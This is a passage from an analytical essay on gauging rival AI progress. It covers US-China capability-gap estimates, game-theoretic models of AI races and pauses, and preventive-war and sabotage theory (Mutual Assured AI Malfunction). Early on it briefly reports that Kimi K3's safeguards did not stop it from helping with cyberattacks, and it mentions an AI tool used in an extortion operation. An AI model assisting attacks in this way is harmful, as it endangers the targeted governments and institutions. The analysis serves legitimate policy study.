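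CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have since tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks and failed the hardest levels of a test of writing attacks on software. It still did better than any earlier open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

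These tests are capability intelligence as defined here, although nobody had to steal or intercept anything. They give American officials a reliable minimum for China's AI capabilities, but not a maximum.

### How far behind China is, and how analysts calculate it

To turn test scores into months, CAISI first gives every model a single ability rating. Its method resembles Epoch AI's index, but it rates the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, leaves out the slope, and gives equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks for its comparison over time.

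CAISI then rescales the ratings so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI also plots the best American and Chinese models by release date and fits a trend line to each group. The American line reaches any given rating roughly eight months before the Chinese one.

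The trend lines matter because laboratories release models in steps, and a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to deal with this. An analyst can compare the Chinese model with the American model scoring just below it, compare it with the one scoring just above it, or fit smooth lines to the scores. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January, its successor scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model scored 146 in October. China is then nine months behind measured from the weaker American model, three months behind measured from the stronger one, and a little over five months behind measured from a straight line between the two. scaling01 prefers smooth lines, which are probably the best choice for following a trend, although they can hide a sudden jump.

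Epoch AI's figures have the same problem. It calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimates that open-weight models trail closed models of any nationality by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures are compatible if the best closed models have recently improved faster than 14 points a year.

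Other estimates are percentages, and they make China look much closer. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the lead at 9 per cent for May and 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

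The percentages suggest that the gap in ordinary test scores narrowed during 2026. They are a poor guide to how long China would need to catch up, because a small difference in score can represent months of work when tests are nearly solved. They also come from different sources, so Bloomberg's 6 per cent and China Daily's later 3 per cent may not be on the same scale. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the best documented of these, but it dates from May, and both countries have released stronger models since. An official who needs an estimate should probably use about four to eight months for released models, and allow separately for unreleased ones.

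### Two surprises

DeepSeek's R1 is the better known of the two Chinese models that surprised Americans. Its release in January 2025 led to talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sharp fall in American technology shares. According to the later analysis that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, R1's performance fitted existing trends. Observers also had a more direct warning, because DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024.

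R1 is therefore a poor example of an unforeseeable event. But the right trend is easier to identify afterwards than beforehand, and nobody could have predicted from it which laboratory would get there first. To foresee R1, an analyst also had to know that DeepSeek had enough chips and skilled researchers.

Hastings-Woodhouse treats the panic over R1 as evidence that Western observers tend to overestimate Chinese AI. But investors would not have panicked if they had not underestimated DeepSeek earlier, so they appear to have made first one mistake and then the other. She also notes that several analysts saw R1 as a reason to tighten export controls rather than a reason for American laboratories to go faster.

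The second surprise came in June 2026, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that customers had until then mostly chosen between cheaper, weaker Chinese models and expensive American ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the cost to run. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had gained on the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. The same week, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, "not years".

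Outsiders cannot tell how badly the agencies misjudged China. The Axios article relies on unnamed officials and does not give the forecast that turned out to be wrong. The public threat assessment three months earlier contained no figure that anyone could check. The Japanese example is also weaker than it sounds. Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including those of American laboratories. It may give users very strong results, but it does not show that Japan can train such a model itself.

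GLM-5.2 would have surprised anyone who relied on CAISI's trend. With a lag of eight months, the best Chinese model of June 2026 should have matched an American model from about October 2025, but GPT-5.5 was only a few months old. However, DeepSeek's V4 had also looked about two months behind on its developer's tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. Kimi K3, which was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. China had therefore probably advanced less at these tasks, the ability that most worried the Five Eyes, than the rankings suggested.

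Officials did not agree on the size of the lead before or after the release. That June, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, Axios reported, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate. Trump told the same outlet that "we're beating China by a lot". By July the advances had left American AI policy at a "crucial crossroads", according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

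### What China does, and why the public cases are mostly thefts

China's government has published nothing about American models that is comparable to CAISI's reports. However, an article on Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows that senior officials follow those models closely. Chen may have had secret reports, but he could have reached his judgement from the companies' own publications alone.

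Chinese intelligence services presumably try to find out what American laboratories have not released, since they have a strong motive and governments have always spied on important foreign weapons programmes. Chinese companies accused of distillation would also have learned a lot about what American models do well by reading millions of their answers. They could have passed what they learned on to their government, but there is no public evidence that they did.

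American congressional hearings in 2026 dealt mainly with problems other than gauging foreign AI, such as the theft of capabilities. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's finding in November, about capabilities extracted from American models, also concerned theft.

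The main AI example at the Senate hearing in March was an August 2025 operation, described by Gabbard, in which hackers used an AI tool to extort money or other concessions from governments, health services and religious institutions by threatening them over stolen data. Defense One called the operation China-run, but Gabbard did not say who was behind it in her statement as delivered. The case shows how criminals or spies might use AI, but it involved neither stealing AI technology nor gauging a rival's AI, and it offers little evidence of what they know about American laboratories.

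Most public cases concern theft, and successful gauging rarely becomes public. Copying files often leaves a record that prosecutors can show to a court, but an engineer who tells a foreign contact how well the next model performs may leave no record, and the laboratory loses nothing it would notice. A company that finds it has been copied can complain publicly and ask for protection, whereas the spy's government has good reason to stay silent, since disclosure could expose the source and prompt the laboratory to tighten its rules. The American government, for example, kept its Corona satellite photographs secret until 1995, more than 30 years after they had helped to disprove the missile gap.

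The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence about how often governments gauge foreign AI. The public record would probably look much as it does now whether intelligence services on both sides were doing this often and well or trying and failing. The surprise over GLM-5.2 suggests that American agencies did not have a complete picture of Chinese laboratories, but they could have had good sources in some companies and none in Z.ai.

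### A separate body to estimate rivals' progress

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025 that, if the American government runs a project to build human-level AI, it should have a separate body track rivals. The people building the AI would have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress, because a close race would justify more money and fewer delays for safety. This body could be an office in the Defense Department, like the former Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military and technological trends. It would combine public research with secret intelligence. For example, it could use electricity-grid data to monitor Chinese data centres, and check whether smuggled chips were undermining export controls.

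The proposal draws on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that false beliefs about German and Soviet progress made the project's leaders accept more risk, including a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. General Groves is an example of the conflict of interest. He ran both the bomb project and the mission to investigate Germany's, and he was slow to accept that Germany had no bomb. But his dual role also helped the mission, because he knew what a bomb project needed and could tell his investigators what to look for.

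The new body's analysts would likewise need to know what had worked in the American project. Strictly separating them from its results would make them more independent but less competent. It would be better for the builders to share technical information with the analysts but take no part in deciding the estimate's conclusions or who may see it.

Separation would also leave other motives in place. An office inside the Defense Department might lean towards high estimates that supported the department's budget, as the Air Force did during the missile gap. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the body write detailed plans for crises, such as a Chinese threat of war or the discovery that China had reached human-level AI first. Officials who regularly prepare for such events may come to think them more likely, and their office matters more if others agree. Assigning estimates and plans to two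 different offices would reduce this risk but make coordination somewhat harder.

While private companies build American AI, the intelligence agencies are already separate from the builders. The companies can still influence the agencies, because officials depend on them for technical advice and claims about the size of the American lead. An independent office with enough experts of its own would rely on the companies less. It would cost little compared with a frontier training run and would be worth having even before any government project begins.

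Independence would help less with surprises such as GLM-5.2, where the agencies apparently underestimated China. For those, the office would need better sources and a record of its own mistakes, ideally kept by someone outside it who compared its forecasts with CAISI's scores.

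## Whether knowing a rival's level makes a race safer

If American and Chinese agencies could each learn how good the other's best unreleased model was, both governments might calm down, since exaggerated fears drove several earlier races. But in a well-known mathematical model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely as the competitors learn more. This is an information hazard, a harm from knowing something true. In later models, the hazard appears only in some kinds of race.

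### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

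μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, dropping all precautions helps a team twice as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. If μ is 10, capability nearly always decides the race.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes a developer with low enmity, who would rather see an enemy win than have either side cause an accident and may decide that extra speed is not worth the danger.

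Armstrong and colleagues then compare three cases that differ in what the teams know. In each, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the first regime, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams chooses the same safety level s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1.

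In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. A team wins if every other team is weaker, and stronger teams can take more precautions. Balancing gain against loss as before gives s × e(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams, this is x/(1 + e).

In the third, everyone knows every team's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader is any safer than that, the second team does better by overtaking it. The most safety the leader can keep therefore rises with its lead, from none when the two teams are tied to full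 safety when the gap is wide enough.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster, in per cent:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own level | Everyone knows both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75 | 83 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 78 | 67 |

The top row shows the information hazard. When nobody knows anything, the benefit to a team of a small cut in safety exactly equals the harm, even at full safety, so neither team makes one. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. When both know everything, the leader takes some risk whenever the gap in capability is below 1, which happens in three-quarters of races. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the winner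 chooses a safety level of 0.95, because it is near the top of the range and probably ahead. If each also knows its rival's, the winner's safety level falls to 0.1.

In the bottom row, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Capability matters little there, so a team that knows only its own level fears that a slightly more reckless rival will beat it. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 0.5, chooses a safety level of only one third. If the teams have capabilities of 0.45 and 0.1 and each knows the other's, the leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.7. The other team still gets half the value of a win if the leader succeeds safely, so it would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake.

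The middle rows show that which regime is safer depends more on μ than on enmity. With two teams and μ no larger than e, full knowledge is never more dangerous than private knowledge, and it is safer whenever e is below 1. When μ is large, full knowledge can be much more dangerous. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with private knowledge and 9.7 per cent with full knowledge. The risk is lower with private knowledge because a dangerous winner must have low capability, which requires both teams to be weak and is therefore rare, whereas with full knowledge the teams only have to be close in capability.

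Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if no team knows any team's level, including its own, or if every team knows every level. If each team knows only its own level, the effect depends on μ. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent if μ is 5, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

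The safest regime, in which developers do not know even their own capabilities, is probably no longer available. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI developers were effectively in this position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Laboratories in 2026 can test their own models, even if they do not know how far they are from a decisive one. Spying can therefore only move a race from private knowledge towards full knowledge, which raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent in the top row and lowers it from 78 to 67 per cent in the bottom row. Reducing enmity (e) can matter more. With full knowledge and μ at 2, halving e lowers the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

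### What changes when luck matters

The danger in the 2013 model depends on a strong assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. In a close race, a team that would otherwise lose can therefore be sure of winning by cutting safety slightly. The race is safer when teams do not know where their rivals stand, because they cannot count on such a cut to win. It is safer for much the same reason when luck helps decide the winner, or when second place is valuable. If either is important in real AI races, competitors can learn more about each other with less danger.

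Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, but state 1 now wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 95 per cent at m = 30. As m grows without limit, the 2013 model returns.

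Full knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart the states are. If they learn that the gap is wide, both have less reason to cut corners, because the leader is fairly safe from being overtaken and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they learn that the race is close, both may drop their precautions to get slightly ahead.

How bad the second effect is depends on m. Under the model's equations, two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of 2 divided by the product of m and enmity, capped at 1, which is full safety. With enmity at 0.9, they take no risks until m passes about 2.2, and their safety then falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. When knowledge is private, much of the danger instead comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind. As luck becomes more important, these states win more often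 and become more careful only slowly.

With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and riskier when m is above it. A race at m = 6 is quite predictable. A leader ahead by 0.48, the average gap in capability at this μ, would have about a 95 per cent chance of winning if both states were equally careful. Even above m = 6, public knowledge need not add much risk. If m is infinite, the 2013 formulas apply, and at these values they give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

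Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow the loser's tests to cause a disaster. This raises the risk in every regime, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This assumption is probably closer to AI, where a laboratory in second place can also build and run a dangerous model.

They illustrate the model with four cases, which they sort by how much risk the state that was behind took:

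| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the ICBM race |
| Public knowledge | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, so its rivals did not know they had fallen behind and did not race to catch up. After the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the United States revived a delayed satellite project and reached orbit four months later. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

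The cases make the model easier to understand, but they are weak evidence for it. Nobody measured the risk in any of them, and countries may also stay out of a nuclear race because they fear sanctions or rely on allies. The ICBM race fits worst because American officials were misled about the missile gap, while states with private knowledge in the model are only uncertain about their rivals.

### Whether an AI race is decisive

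Much of the disagreement about this information hazard is therefore about the value of m. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. This is only weak evidence that m was low, because the laboratories might have invested far more without competition.

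The small leads between laboratories in 2026 can support either view of how decisive the race is. Competitors often catch up within months and earn money from models that are not the best, so being first with any one model does not win the race. But if AI begins to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. Developers who expected this would treat the race as highly decisive, even if they were wrong.

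Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether extra effort would produce a weapon in time for the war. By 1942 the range had narrowed greatly, and American spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that decisiveness had increased. If AI follows the same pattern, knowing a rival's level is most likely to help early, when researchers are unsure what will work, and most likely to do harm near the end, when governments will want it most.

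Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between rivals increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low, so close races are not always the most dangerous. A government that dreads its rival's victory may take more risks when it learns that it is behind, while a less hostile one may accept second place. Chinese officials who read a report that China was eight months behind might therefore act recklessly or resign themselves to losing, depending on what they thought the United States would do with its lead.

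### When only one side spies

In the public regime of both models, everyone has exact information about everyone else, and everyone knows this. Real spies usually report to one side, make mistakes, and try to keep the target from noticing. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future research.

Game theorists have studied spying in other settings, as in Solan and Yariv's "Games with Espionage" (2004), but often the spy is trying to learn what an opponent will do, not how capable it is. In "Games with Planned Actions and Scouting" (2024), each player chooses one of two plans and then receives a report on the other's plan, which is right more than half the time. If either player then revises its plan, both start again. An accurate report can therefore soon become useless, because the other side is also spying and reacting to what it learns.

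*Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) deals with spying that the target does not know about. In one version, a seeker may secretly be able to see where a hider has gone, and the hider can end the game if it suspects this. A patient seeker who can see the hider misses on purpose several times before using what it knows. A government with a good source in a foreign laboratory might face the same choice. If it suddenly repaired exactly the software that the laboratory's unreleased model could break into, the laboratory might guess that it was being spied on.

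The 2013 model is simple enough to extend to a case with one hidden spy. Suppose two teams choose the safety levels that suit private knowledge, but one secretly learns the other's capability, y. The spying team can then work out its rival's score and take just enough risk to beat it.

With e = 1 and μ = 2, a target with capability y has a safety level and a score of y/2 each. A spying team with capability x can win with a safety level just under x − y/2, or with full safety if that figure is above 1. It takes less risk than it would without spying when it is ahead, and more when it is behind. Averaged over all possible capabilities, these effects cancel out exactly, and the chance of disaster stays at 33 per cent. But the spying team's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. With e and μ both at 0.5, the spying team wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from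 78 to 76 per cent.

In these examples, hidden spying affects who wins much more than how dangerous the race is. Each side therefore has a strong reason to spy even if spying does nothing for safety. The result would probably be worse if the target suspected spying. The spying team plans to win by a very small margin, so the target could beat it by being slightly more reckless than expected. The spying team would then need a larger margin, and both might end up taking more risk.

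Mistakes also matter, and overestimating a rival does different damage from underestimating it. Suppose, again with e = 1 and μ = 2, that the spying team's capability is 1.5 and the target's is 0.5. The spying team can win with full safety. If its spy wrongly reports that the target's capability is 1.5, the team cuts its safety to 0.75 and creates an unnecessary 25 per cent chance of disaster. If the target's capability really is 1.5 and the spy reports 0.5, the team chooses full safety and loses. A government that fears defeat more than accidents will prefer to overestimate, much as CIA analysts did when they leaned towards the worst case about Soviet weapons.

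### Whether knowledge makes a pause easier

Competitors could also agree to stop, an option the 2013 model leaves out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from losing control is C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The other important number, σ, represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

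More uncertainty makes a pause easier. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Uncertainty σ | Smallest C at which a state pauses if its rival also pauses | Smallest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When uncertainty is low, a state that breaks the agreement can be fairly confident of winning, so only the fear of a very damaging disaster will hold it back. When uncertainty is higher, it gains less by cheating.

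However, σ enters the formulas exactly as luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. It equals 1/m, where m is decisiveness, so σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to decisiveness values of 10 and 5. One state always wins in the model that uses σ, so that model does not really cover the possibility that superintelligence is impossible. It supports the claim that luck makes restraint easier more strongly than it supports the claim that doubts about feasibility do.

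Both states in the model know the size of the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the gap would also make a pause easier, but they did not model it. Their formulas support the idea in at least one case. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one state is ahead by 0.2. If both know which state is ahead, the leader will join a pause, but the laggard will join only if C is at least 3.6. If neither knows, both will join when C is only about 0.7. In this example, spying could prevent a pause that both governments would otherwise have agreed to, because the one that learned it was behind would have more to gain from racing.

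A pause also requires each side to find out whether the other has stopped. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that it would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model the problem with two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until each chooses to stop for good. In the model, the danger comes from the more advanced firm and ends once both have stopped.

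If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point in every equilibrium. At that point the risk outweighs the profit from going further alone, so a firm that stops can trust its rival to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the rival of a firm that stops may keep racing for a long time, and racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if a unit of time is a year, this equilibrium exists only when the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. But each year of racing in that example is extremely dangerous, which makes stopping attractive even when the news is slow.

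Faster news can make a race more dangerous if each firm also suspects that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. Suppose, with the same values as before, that each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years, two rational firms can still agree to stop at once. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Each firm now loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If news takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile again, because a rational rival will quickly follow.

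Fudenberg and Koh are writing about whether a rival has stopped training, not how capable it is. Ordinary capability intelligence might be slow to detect a halt. An agency that tests released models would notice it months late, since a laboratory can keep releasing models it trained earlier. A source inside the laboratory could report it within days. For a pause, learning quickly and reliably whether a rival is still training may be more useful than a precise estimate of its level.

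### How people behave in simulated races

People may not behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online to play companies in two-company races, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that went further won a prize, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

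The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who generally disliked risk would choose unsafe development less often, but that prediction also failed.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The effect of position was less clear. When both had just played safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, each step ahead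 slightly raised the estimated odds. The evidence that falling behind causes recklessness is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Participants could always see their rival's progress, accumulated risk and last choice, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been safer without this information. They also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster might harm everyone. Still, if governments copy their rivals as the participants did, a report that a rival is skipping safety tests may do more harm than a report that its model is very good. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The next step is to hide the rival's progress from half of the pairs.

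Strategy games offer weaker evidence about secrecy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either choice secret from the other teams.

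When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. This resembles the hazard in the 2013 model, but the players could also build on each other's published results, so the shared technology may have sped them up, rather than the knowledge of who was ahead. Secrecy did not bring calm either, as teams hacked each other widely and the success of a secret project often depended on keeping intruders out. Some players signed agreements not to advance the technology, then secretly advanced it.

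Spying in the games usually went together with theft. In one typical move, the Chinese government broke into Alphabet, Google's parent company, to monitor its research and take some of it. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, so the games provide little evidence of what happens when a spy brings back only an estimate of a rival's level. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, which suggests that the race in the game was not very decisive, though the designers chose how fast the technology advanced.

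The facilitators who decided the outcomes of players' moves had also helped design the game and later wrote the paper. Only 17 of the 43 sessions had written records, and many players already worked on AI risk or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that the mathematical models leave out than for estimating how likely they are. One such possibility is that a government that learns it is losing may attack the leader instead of trying to catch up.

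## Whether deterrence and sabotage can rest on such estimates

A government that expects a rival's AI to bring a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. That decision depends on a forecast, so an estimate of how close the rival is to that advantage can prompt an attack.

Nuclear weapons raised the same temptation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries developed nuclear weapons.

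### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both sides lose something by it and could instead agree on the likely result. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30, so both would prefer any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70.

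One obstacle to a deal is private information. If B thinks A's chance of winning is only 30 per cent, B expects 60 from a war and will offer A no more than 40, which A will refuse. A can say that it is stronger than B thinks, but it would say so even if it were weak. It could prove this by showing B its weapons, but B might then learn how to defeat them. Good spying could show B how strong A is and so prevent the war.

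AI may make such mistakes more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts cannot easily count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two states might go to war, each expecting to win. One state might also not know that the other's hackers had already broken into its systems.

Spying helps much less with the second obstacle, which is that a state cannot bind itself to behave well once it is stronger. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60 to 20 per cent next year, when B finishes a powerful AI. B can promise to keep to this year's terms, but next year A could expect only 10 from a war, so B could force A to accept little more than that. A may prefer to fight now, when it can expect 50, and a precise estimate of B's progress would only help A decide when to attack.

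### What the nuclear record shows

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that may be building a nuclear weapon and a rival with imperfect intelligence about its progress. Without an agreement, the rival waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The outcome depends on chance, because neither side can predict when the programme will advance or when the rival will find out. The programme may succeed before the rival expects it to, or the rival may attack when the programme is still far from success.

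A lack of news can be enough to cause a crisis. Suppose a bomb requires two steps. A country has a 30 per cent chance each year of finishing the first and, from the year after it does, a 10 per cent chance each year of finishing the second. It then tests the bomb, and everyone can detect the test. If its rival sees no test and learns nothing else, the rival should put the chance that the country has finished the first step at 30 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after three and 79 per cent after five. One reliable report that the first step is still unfinished would bring that chance back to zero.

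The historical evidence fits the model fairly well. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases where the estimated time to a bomb was under four years, and in 1.9 per cent of the rest. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was short. How close a programme seemed to a bomb therefore predicted an attack better than its existence alone.

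The threefold difference is imprecise, because even at the higher rate, 219 cases would include only about 13 attacks. Montgomery's study of American errors also suggests that governments may estimate that a country is closer to a bomb if they are already hostile to it, so hostility could explain both the estimate and the attack. The figures also show that governments usually did not attack even when they thought a bomb was near.

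Better monitoring can make a government more willing to wait, because it expects to notice danger in time, and the rival's programme may succeed during the delay. Bas and Coe therefore warn that policies meant to improve monitoring may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a more hopeful result for perfect monitoring. If a state is certain that its rival would see it arming and attack, it does not arm, so there is peace. If it might arm unseen, it may be tempted to try, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. In a post about their theory, Debs and Monteiro challenge the common view that misperception or other irrational behaviour caused the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They argue that attacking a country that turns out to have no weapons can still be a rational response to uncertainty.

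The two results are compatible because perfect monitoring makes it impossible to arm in secret, while a modest improvement in monitoring may mainly make the watcher more patient. Spying on AI laboratories is much closer to a modest improvement than to perfect monitoring.

### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that countries developing AI could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think this standoff already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and disrupt, and they recommend steps to make it more stable.

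Their argument has five premises, and all but the first depend on somebody seeing a rival's progress:

| Premise | Does it depend on seeing a rival's progress? |
|---|---|
| A state that alone controlled superintelligence, or lost control of it, would threaten every other state's survival | No, but it requires a forecast of what such an AI could do |
| States will notice when a rival makes a bid for dominance | Yes |
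| They can distinguish such a bid from ordinary AI development and use | Yes, including what a data centre is being used for |
| They can disable the project before it succeeds | Yes, including where it is and how long it has left |
| A state considering a bid will expect this and hold back | Yes, because it must believe that its rivals can see it |

The clearest example of a bid for dominance is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems carrying out AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times as fast, a decade's worth of AI development would take a year.

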